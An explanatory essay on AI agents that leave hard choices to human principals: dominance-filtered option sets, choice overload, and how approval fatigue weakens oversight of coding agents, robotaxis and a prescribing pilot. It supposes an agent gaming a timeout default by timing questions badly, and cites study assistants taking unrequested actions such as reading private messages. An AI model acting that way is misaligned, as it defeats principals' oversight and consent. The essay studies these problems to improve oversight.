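If several people share the account, those who choose first can use it all. If a doctor on the day shift uses up the whole tolerance, doctors on the night shift can choose only the best treatment. The hospital could give each shift its own allowance and carry forward whatever that shift does not use.

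## When the permissible set is large

The investment agent filtered four projects and had two left to show the principal. An agent that can generate a thousand projects may have hundreds left, and a principal who can't read them all has less choice than the length of the list suggests.

### Why permissible sets grow

Suppose the agent uses Pareto optimization to filter 1,000 options scored on several criteria. If the scores are random and the criteria are independent, a short argument gives E(n, d), the expected number of options that remain when n options are scored on d criteria.

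List the options from best to worst on one criterion. Only the options above position k can dominate the option in that position, and they do so only if they also beat it on the other d − 1 criteria. Its chance of surviving is therefore the chance that a random member of a group of k options is undominated on d − 1 criteria, which is E(k, d − 1) / k. Adding up these chances gives

E(n, d) = Σ E(k, d − 1) / k, summing over k = 1, ..., n.

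With one criterion, one option always survives, so E(k, 1) = 1. With two criteria and 1,000 options, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Using the results for two criteria in the same formula gives the numbers for three, and so on.

| Number of options | Two criteria | Three criteria | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 29 | 76 |
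| 1,000,000 | 14 | 104 | 509 |

*Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) traces the mathematics to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. With d criteria and a large number of options n, the expected number of maxima grows like (ln n)^(d−1) / (d − 1)!. With two criteria and 1,000 options, the standard deviation of this number is about 2.4, so a typical menu would have five to ten options.

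Adding criteria lengthens the list of undominated options much faster than adding options does. With two criteria, only 14 of a million options remain, but with ten criteria, about 765 of 1,000 do. The chance that one of two random options dominates the other halves with each added criterion, from 1/2 with two criteria to 1/512 with ten. Real decisions can involve even more criteria, and the guide by Hayes and colleagues cites a study that considered some seventeen objectives in buying a tank. If those objectives were independent, a dominance filter would remove fewer than eight of 1,000 tank designs on average.

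Real criteria are rarely independent. If they all rank the options the same way, only one option remains. If two criteria rank them in opposite orders, all 1,000 remain. Bai and colleagues also consider options spread evenly over a region where an option's scores can't total more than a fixed amount, as might happen if every improvement used the same budget. Of 1,000 such options, about 55 remain with two criteria, 242 with three and 496 with four.

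*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) explains that positive correlation between objectives makes one option more likely to dominate another, and negative correlation makes this less likely. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) found that, in artificial optimization problems, correlation could change the number of undominated solutions by several orders of magnitude. With two objectives, all the undominated solutions always fit in a list of 100, but with five they fit only when the correlation was above 0.5. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also found fewer undominated solutions as correlation rose.

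Stochastic dominance can leave many permissible options even when money is the only objective, because the chance of reaching each amount works like a separate criterion. These criteria are positively correlated, since a project that is likely to pay at least 10 is also likely to pay at least 9. Fewer options therefore remain than if the same number of criteria were independent.

More options become permissible when the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the agent knows only that B and C each have between a 30% and a 50% chance of paying 20. B's average return could be anywhere from 8.8 to 12, and C's from 8.1 to 11.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a rule that permits choosing one option over another if it has the higher average under even one admissible set of probabilities. If C's chance is 50% and B's is 30%, C has the highest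 average of the four projects, so the rule permits C again. D is the only project still excluded, because A always pays more. When the long-term effects of a choice matter and nobody can estimate them well, the range of admissible probabilities may be so wide that the rule permits almost everything.

### How large the sets are in practice

In 1985 Vijay Bawa and colleagues tested dominance on the past returns of 896 securities. First-order dominance left 682 of them. Second-order dominance, which also assumes that investors dislike risk, left 35.

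They then removed securities that no expected utility maximizer needs because a mixture of others is better, as a mixture of A and B is better than project E. To find such a mixture, the agent looks for a weight w on A, with 1 − w on B, that makes the mixture at least as likely as E to reach every amount:

- The mixture reaches 9 with probability w + 0.5(1 − w). E does so with probability 0.75, so w must be at least 0.5.
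- The mixture reaches 20 with probability 0.5(1 − w). E does so with probability 0.25, so w can be at most 0.5.

Only a weight of 0.5 works. It gives the coin toss between A and B that beats E, so the agent can remove E. With more options, a computer finds the weights by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints like these. This pruning reduced the 682 securities to 454, and the 35 to 25.

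Röpke and colleagues extended the method to several objectives. Their program looks for weights that make the mixture's cumulative probabilities no higher than the option's at every combination of scores. It also adds up how far the mixture is ahead of the option on each objective separately. The program removes the option if the largest possible total is above zero.

The experiments tested this pruning on randomly generated decision problems with two objectives, five of each size. The small problems had 5 situations, 2 actions and up to 3 steps, and the large ones had 15 situations, 4 actions and up to 7 steps. The last two columns of the table show how much of the undominated set remained after pruning and how much would remain if the agent compared only average results.

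| Problem size | Undominated policies | Left after pruning | Left when comparing averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 96% | 40% |
| Medium | 372 | 61% | 6% |
| Large | 639 | 53% | 3% |

Pruning a large problem therefore still leaves more than 300 policies. The full sets may be larger, because Röpke and colleagues had to limit them to finish the calculation. They rounded probabilities to three decimals and merged similar policies whenever an intermediate set exceeded a limit of 10 to 20 policies, depending on the size of the problem. Even with these limits, a large problem took 17 hours on average. They expect real problems to have more structure than random ones, which could make the sets larger or smaller.

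Comparing averages would shorten the list to about 20, but it can remove the best policy for someone who will carry out the choice only once. Mixture pruning is safer because, when the outcomes are sums of money, it keeps a best option for everyone who ranks gambles by expected utility. But Tarsney points out that the best-known rivals to expected utility also obey stochastic dominance, and some people who follow those theories would want E. For example, someone who gives a 25% chance of a large gain more weight than its probability may prefer E to both A and B. Pruning E therefore requires an assumption about the principal that the dominance rule does not.

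### Choosing from a long list

The best-known evidence that too many options can put people off is a field experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a California grocery store, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

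Later studies often failed to find the same effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost zero, but results varied widely, with large selections discouraging people in some experiments and helping them in others.

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results. They found that large selections cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they are trying to choose rather than just browsing.

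A menu of undominated options is likely to meet several of these conditions, because every comparison involves a trade-off, some principals are unsure what they want, and all of them have to choose something. The average effect of zero is therefore not very reassuring for the reserving design. However, many of the experiments involved small purchases, and a principal investing a family's savings may be willing to study a list that would deter someone buying jam.

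Ward (2023), in *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, reviewed this research with AI decision support in mind. Ward argues that more choice can make people more confident while making the decision harder, less satisfying and worse in its results. This challenges some practitioners' assumption that AI should offer people more courses of action than they could think of themselves because it can process more information. The drawbacks of more choice are smaller when people are familiar with the options and larger when the decision is complex or takes effort. An agent therefore has reason to show a short menu to a principal who rarely makes such decisions and a longer one to an expert.

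### Ways to shorten the list

An agent could show the principal a random sample, which requires no assumption about what the principal wants. If it picks 20 of 639 policies, the sample has only a 3% chance of including the principal's favorite, but about an 88% chance of including at least one from the principal's top tenth. But if only one policy in the set avoids bankruptcy, the sample will probably miss it.

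Clustering spreads the menu more evenly. The agent groups similar options and shows one from each group, but someone has to define similarity. Röpke and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to merge policies during their calculations. It compares how much probability two options give to the same outcomes. By this measure, a guaranteed 10 is as far from a guaranteed 11 as from a guaranteed 1,000, because neither pair shares an outcome. They suggest optimal transport as an alternative, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one option into the other. That makes 10 and 11 close, as most people would expect. It also makes 9.9 and 10 nearly identical, so the agent might show only the 9.9 to a principal who has to repay a loan of 10.

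The agent can also ask questions, as Zintgraf and colleagues' system does. The system asks users to compare options because people find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than to give each film a score. It uses the answers to estimate how much the user would like every other option and how uncertain each estimate is. It then shows the option with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far.

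Before the first answer, the system assumes that the user cares equally about every objective. In simulations, this assumption improved early results but hindered the system as answers accumulated, so Zintgraf and colleagues recommend dropping it after a few questions. The system also assumes that the answers reflect a single utility function. If a user reverses an earlier comparison, it keeps both answers and treats the conflict as noise. If a principal were torn between two options, the system would keep trying to estimate a preference that does not exist.

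A stricter form of dominance shortens the list the most, as second-order dominance did with the 896 securities, but it can be wrong for a principal who needs a large gain. Leaving out criteria also shortens the list. If the criteria are independent, going from four to two cuts the expected list from 76 options to between 7 and 8. But the principal then can't use the missing criteria to choose, and may not know that the agent considered them.

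Each of these methods except random sampling relies on a judgment about what matters to the principal, which the dominance rule does not supply. Random sampling avoids this but gives up the coverage guarantee. If the agent or its designers choose the method without telling anyone, they gain some of the agenda setter's power over the final choice.

The principal can make many of these judgments instead. An agent with 639 permissible policies can report that number and offer a few filters. The principal might rule out any policy with more than a 5% chance of bankruptcy, or ask to see only policies that differ by at least $1,000. The agent would apply the filter, report how many policies it removed, and keep them available in case the principal changes their mind. Someone still has to decide which filters to offer, but the principal can understand a handful of filters more easily than hundreds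 of policies.

### How background uncertainty shrinks the set

A list may also be shorter than it first appears, because uncertainty about the rest of the principal's wealth can make B dominate A, as Tarsney's work implies. Choosing B instead of A is equally likely to add 10 to total wealth or subtract 6. For any target for total wealth, B can help if A would leave the principal short by up to 10, and it can hurt if A would leave them above the target by less than 6. If all totals near the target are about equally likely, the first situation is more common because it covers a wider range, so B is more likely than A to reach the target.

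For B to dominate A, this has to hold for every target, including very low ones. Below the average, totals become more likely as they approach it, so the principal is more likely to end up just above a low target than just below it, which favors A. With a Laplace distribution of scale s, in thousands of dollars, the likelihood changes by a factor of up to e^(16/s) over the whole $16,000 range. That factor is about 5 for a scale of $10,000 and 2.2 for a scale of $20,000.

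The effect appears when the rest of the principal's wealth is as likely to lose money as to gain it, with an average change of zero. If the scale of these changes is 10, the chance of avoiding an overall loss is 81.6% with A and 79.9% with B. A is better for low targets and B for high ones, so the projects are unranked. At a scale of 20, the chance is 69.7% with A and 70.3% with B, and B dominates because it is better for every target. B starts to dominate at a scale of about 15.3.

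Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem gives a general test that is easier to check. It compares curves showing each project's chance of reaching each amount. B's curve is 0.5 higher than A's from 10 to 20, an area of 5, and 0.5 lower from 4 to 10, an area of 3. B is certain to dominate if the ratio of these areas, 5/3, is greater than the largest factor by which the background likelihood can change over a range of 16, which happens when the scale is above about 31. The test is stricter than necessary, since B already dominates at 15.3, but it works for any pair of options and any background distribution.

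The next table shows which guaranteed payments remain unranked against B as background uncertainty increases. B dominates payments smaller than these, and larger ones dominate B.

| Scale of background uncertainty | Payments unranked against B |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 20 |
| 10 | 9.1 to 14.9 |
| 20 | 10.4 to 13.6 |
| 100 | 11.7 to 12.3 |

As the scale grows, the range narrows toward B's average of 12. Tarsney proves that if the background has thick enough tails, meaning that extreme totals do not become unlikely too quickly, dominance comes closer to ranking options by their averages. An agent that accounts for enough background uncertainty would therefore usually have just one permissible option and no choice to refer to its principal.

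Long shots are an exception. Tarsney considers an option with a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives, against doing nothing. Acting is better on average when p is above 25%. With a background scale of about 167 lives, dominance requires acting when p is above about 25.2%, which leaves almost no room for choice. If the option might instead save 2,000 lives, acting is better on average when p is above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only above about 0.3%, so a person may choose either option when p is between those figures.

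The same happens with investments. At a background scale of 20, A and B both dominate the one-in-a-million chance of $21,000. The one-in-a-million chance of $20 billion remains permissible, as does B. That chance would not dominate even A unless the background scale exceeded about $12.5 billion.

Unlike second-order dominance, this way of shortening the list does not assume that the principal dislikes risk. Even a very cautious principal is better off with B at a scale of 20, provided they care only about total wealth and the background estimate is right. The coverage guarantee still holds, so removing A from the menu does not harm such a principal. But the result depends on three assumptions that the agent could get wrong.

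The estimate has to be right about very unlikely events. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), an independent study of the same effect, shows that background uncertainty creates dominance only if its tails are thick enough. A normal distribution's tails are too thin, so B would never dominate A, however large the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 100, A would be better only for targets more than six standard deviations below the average, but that would keep A on the menu. Tarsney replies that anyone who gives some credence to a thick-tailed distribution should have thick-tailed uncertainty overall. Whether or not that is right, few investors would want their menu to depend on events with a probability below one in a billion.

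The calculation also requires the rest of the principal's wealth to be independent of the project. If B tends to pay only 4 in years when the principal's business is failing, A may be valuable because it pays 10 in those years.

Finally, total wealth must be what the principal cares about. Tarsney's main case is someone who cares about the total amount of value in the world, which is so uncertain that dominance would settle most ordinary choices. But if a principal has to repay a loan of 10 from the project's own returns, only A is certain to cover the payment, however uncertain everything else is. Before it removes A, the agent should therefore ask whether to judge the project by itself or as part of the principal's total wealth. It should also show what uncertainty it has assumed, because changing that assumption from 10 to 20 determines whether the principal has a choice.

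## When choices come too fast or too often

The principal in the investment example can take an evening to choose between projects A and B. Other agents face choices that must be made within a second, or so many choices that no one person could consider them all. Extra staff might help when there are too many choices but plenty of time for each, but they can't help when a single choice allows less time than a person needs to understand the options.

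At two minutes each, one person can judge 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, so judging 10,000 in a day would take 42 people. Hiring them makes sense if any competent person could decide, as when the task is to catch mistakes. It is less useful for reserved choices, because most of the 42 would be choosing on someone else's behalf.

The calculation assumes that one principal makes all the decisions. If an agent serves 10,000 people and asks each of them one question, each person spends only two minutes on it.

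### When a question takes too long

Wang's example of fast decision-making is a self-driving car. At every time step, the planning software compares several paths and picks the one with the best total score, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Some of these selections could be hard choices, for example between braking sharply and passing closer to a cyclist. If the software replans ten times a second, an hour's drive includes 36,000 selections.

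Wang argues that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and make it dangerous. A driver who has been reading needs several seconds to look up and understand the road, and by then the moment to choose has passed. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses of AI, and suggests concentrating on hard choices that agents make slowly and rarely.

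This argument rules out asking the driver about each path, but engineers still shape the choice by using test scenarios to set the weights. Wang notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear the risks of driving. A person could decide how much room the car gives cyclists, but only as a general rule set before the trip.

Waymo's robotaxis send some questions to remote assistants during a trip. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars send questions at once. In December 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than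 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the burst of requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy assistants can then answer 140 a minute, so if all 3,000 cars sent a request at once, the last would wait more than 21 minutes. A system that handles its average load can therefore fail when many agents meet the same problem at once. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

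Outsiders can't easily judge how much these cars rely on people. *Senator calls for federal oversight* (Axios, 2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Markey's office says every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from those staff, though a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

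An agent that reserves choices also needs a rule for answers that arrive too late. If the principal picks A after A's guaranteed return has fallen from 10 to 3, the agent should tell them about the drop and ask again instead of investing.

### The objection that asking does not scale

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to leaving options unranked because an agent must eventually act on one of them. Spizzirri sees a problem with each of three ways to select it. A built-in weighting imposes a trade-off that human values do not supply, an arbitrary pick gives up the claim to follow those values, and asking a person each time becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

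Spizzirri gives no numbers. The objection clearly applies to a principal who has to make 10,000 decisions a day, but clearly not to one who makes ten a week.

Spizzirri also objects that each answer shows only what a person chose, not what they ought to choose. This is a problem for a system that tries to learn human values from the answers. It matters less for the reserving design, in which the agent carries out the principal's choice without treating it as evidence of what is right.

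### How people decide under load

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by missing problems it doesn't report. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid made both kinds of error, even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

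Supervisory control means overseeing machines that do most of the work themselves. In a 2007 study of it, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance dropped significantly with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to do worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. An eight-hour day has time for 240 two-minute decisions, but by that standard a person should make no more than 168.

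Coding agents provide more recent evidence, because many ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

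The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why automated review would replace most requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it may also be that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Software can outperform people at this task because there is a right answer, which is to refuse the command. When two projects are both permissible, there may be no right answer, so this result is not a reason to let software choose between them.

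Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of research that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be watching the agent and stepping in when needed, instead of approving actions in advance. This can work for visible mistakes, but when an agent quietly chooses one permissible option over another, there is no mistake for the user to notice.

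A long record of approvals is weak evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Requests can also leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval.

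*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who began to tire after 25 requests. The reviewer let through 57% of the danger when the system referred every action, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of them.

### Does a menu prevent routine approval?

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. But the difference may have little to do with the form of the question, because a plan concerns what the user wants done, while a permission request often concerns a technical step. Both are yes-or-no questions, so neither figure shows how people respond to a list of options.

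A menu has no "yes" button, but a tired principal can still take the first option every time. If the agent lists two options in random order, an auditor can estimate how common this is. Suppose a fraction f of choices go to the first option automatically, and the principal makes the rest after reading both. The first option then wins with probability

f + (1 − f) / 2.

If principals choose the first option 70% of the time, f is 0.4, so about 40% of the choices are automatic.

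Showing options in random order also limits what the agent can gain from these automatic choices. A principal who always says yes gets whatever the agent proposes. If the principal instead always takes the first of two shuffled options, each is picked half the time, so chance makes the choice rather than the agent or the principal.

Menus also take longer to answer than yes-or-no requests. If a request takes ten seconds and a menu takes two minutes, a person can answer 2,880 requests in eight hours but only 240 menus. An agent that replaces such requests with menus must therefore ask far fewer questions.

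### Asking only when the stakes are high

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some entirely. An agent could similarly refer only the 240 reserved choices with the highest stakes.

The agent would then settle the other 9,760 itself. If each of those could cost the principal up to $50, the total could reach $488,000, even though no single choice seemed worth asking about. Wang's car has the same problem, because no single path matters much but the overall pattern determines how drivers, passengers and cyclists share the risk. The agent should therefore keep a running total and refer the pattern to the principal when it becomes important.

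The agent may also misjudge the stakes. A choice between two payment dates looks trivial to an agent that doesn't know about the principal's loan. To find such errors, the principal could use part of the day's capacity to review a random sample of the choices the agent considered minor.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions. If a choice is easy to reverse, the agent can make it provisionally and let the principal change it later. This postpones the principal's choice instead of removing it, provided the principal reviews what the agent chose while it can still be reversed.

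### Choosing a policy in advance

A principal who can't judge 10,000 cases may still be able to choose a rule for deciding them, as officials do when they select a policy for allocating livers. For example, an investor could tell the agent to take the project with the better worst case unless another project's average return is at least 3 higher. The agent would then choose A over B, because B's average is only 2 higher.

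A principal who sets a rule keeps control of the general trade-off but gives up the chance to respond to each case. A loan that falls due next month won't affect the choice unless the rule covers loans or the principal remembers to change the rule.

People may also hesitate to make such rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and a second saw only those an automated review passed on. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

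| Result | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that set rules was the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. People who were asked to approve every action approved only 40% of the same seven unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

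Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group with rules faced fewer requests than the group that approved everything. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were also not fully comparable, since Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. But the experiment shows that offering people rules saves little work if they mostly choose "ask".

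Rules for reserved choices might work better without an "ask" setting, so that the principal had to choose between trade-offs. The agent could make this easier by applying each possible rule to last month's cases and showing how the results would have differed. But a principal who is torn between two options may not want to settle every future case of that kind at once.

A rule can also become outdated. Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. The principal could give each rule an expiry date, or have the agent report cases unlike any the principal considered when choosing the rule.

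### Setting a default for when time runs out

An agent can ask the principal and follow a default if no answer arrives in time, such as investing in A after an hour. The principal can still intervene, but if they answer only 240 of 10,000 questions, the default decides the other 97.6%. In practice, the agent or whoever programmed it then makes those decisions, even though the agent is on record as having asked every time.

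The agent could also influence how often the default applies. An agent trying to get B, its default, could send its questions at 3 a.m. or allow ten minutes for a choice that needs an hour. An auditor should therefore record how many choices the principal made and how long the agent waited before applying the default to the others.

Doing nothing by default can also cause harm. During the San Francisco outage, the cars that waited for an answer helped block the streets. A good default keeps as many options open as possible. For example, the money can stay in a savings account while both projects are still available. If every default closes off something important, the principal should choose the default in advance. That makes it a policy, and the principal still has a chance to intervene.

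### Predicting the choice

The agent could also predict what the principal would choose and act on that prediction. This takes almost none of the principal's time, but they may never learn there was a choice to make. If Chang is right, a prediction also can't replace a commitment the principal hasn't made.

An agent that predicts the principal's choices correctly 95% of the time still gets 500 of 10,000 wrong. If the principal decides a random sample of 240 without seeing the predictions, the measured error rate will usually be within three percentage points of the true one. This measures the agent's overall accuracy well enough, but leaves most of the individual mistakes uncorrected. It also works only if the principal has a stable preference to predict, and a principal who is torn may not have one.

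Predictions learned from tired people can be accurate and still useless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so software that predicted "yes" every time would be right about 97% of the time, but it would also approve every dangerous command. An agent should learn from choices the principal made with enough time and attention, even though there will be fewer of them.

### Slowing the process

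The last remedy is to make the agent wait for the principal. At 240 choices a day, a principal would need 42 working days to make 10,000. The principal would still make every choice but would bear any losses from the delay, and some of the projects might close before the principal reached them.

Slowing down is most useful when the agent itself creates the load. An agent that can generate a thousand projects in a minute could instead search for an hour and refer ten good choices to its principal. It can also group questions that depend on the same trade-off. Processes that involve other people, such as trading in a market or driving in traffic, are much harder to slow. Waymo eventually paused its San Francisco service during the outage, which reduced the load on its staff but left customers without rides.

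### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a physician review that loosens in three stages. The last column of the table shows how long the reviews would take, assuming one prescription per patient, two minutes per review, and a physician who checks every prescription in the first two stages.

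| Patients | Physician's role | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the software issues it | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterward | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| After 500 | Reviews a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The second stage does not save the physician time per patient. Patients no longer have to wait for the physician, but the physician cannot stop a bad prescription in advance. That risk is easier to accept for a cream that the patient can stop using than for a treatment with lasting effects. In the third stage, the physician does not see most decisions and can only judge how well the software performs in general.

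The early stages provide limited evidence about safety. If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If routine approval causes the physician to miss half of them, both limits double.

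Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions, shows that the later stages may take time to arrive. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then a random sample of about 10%. About three months after the launch, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

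Nolla and its physicians cannot loosen the review just because it becomes tiresome. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and binds the company to the oversight methods in its proposal. Any change requires signed, written approval from the company and both state agencies. By contrast, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. But patients are not parties to the Utah contract, so the signatories can change the review without their consent.

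The physician's task is mainly to catch unsafe prescriptions, which is different from choosing among safe ones. Two creams might both suit a patient but differ in price, irritation or how often the patient has to apply them. The patient is the natural person to choose between them, and has only one choice to make and plenty of time to think about it. The software could therefore offer every patient a menu of suitable treatments, even once the physician reviews only a weekly sample of prescriptions.
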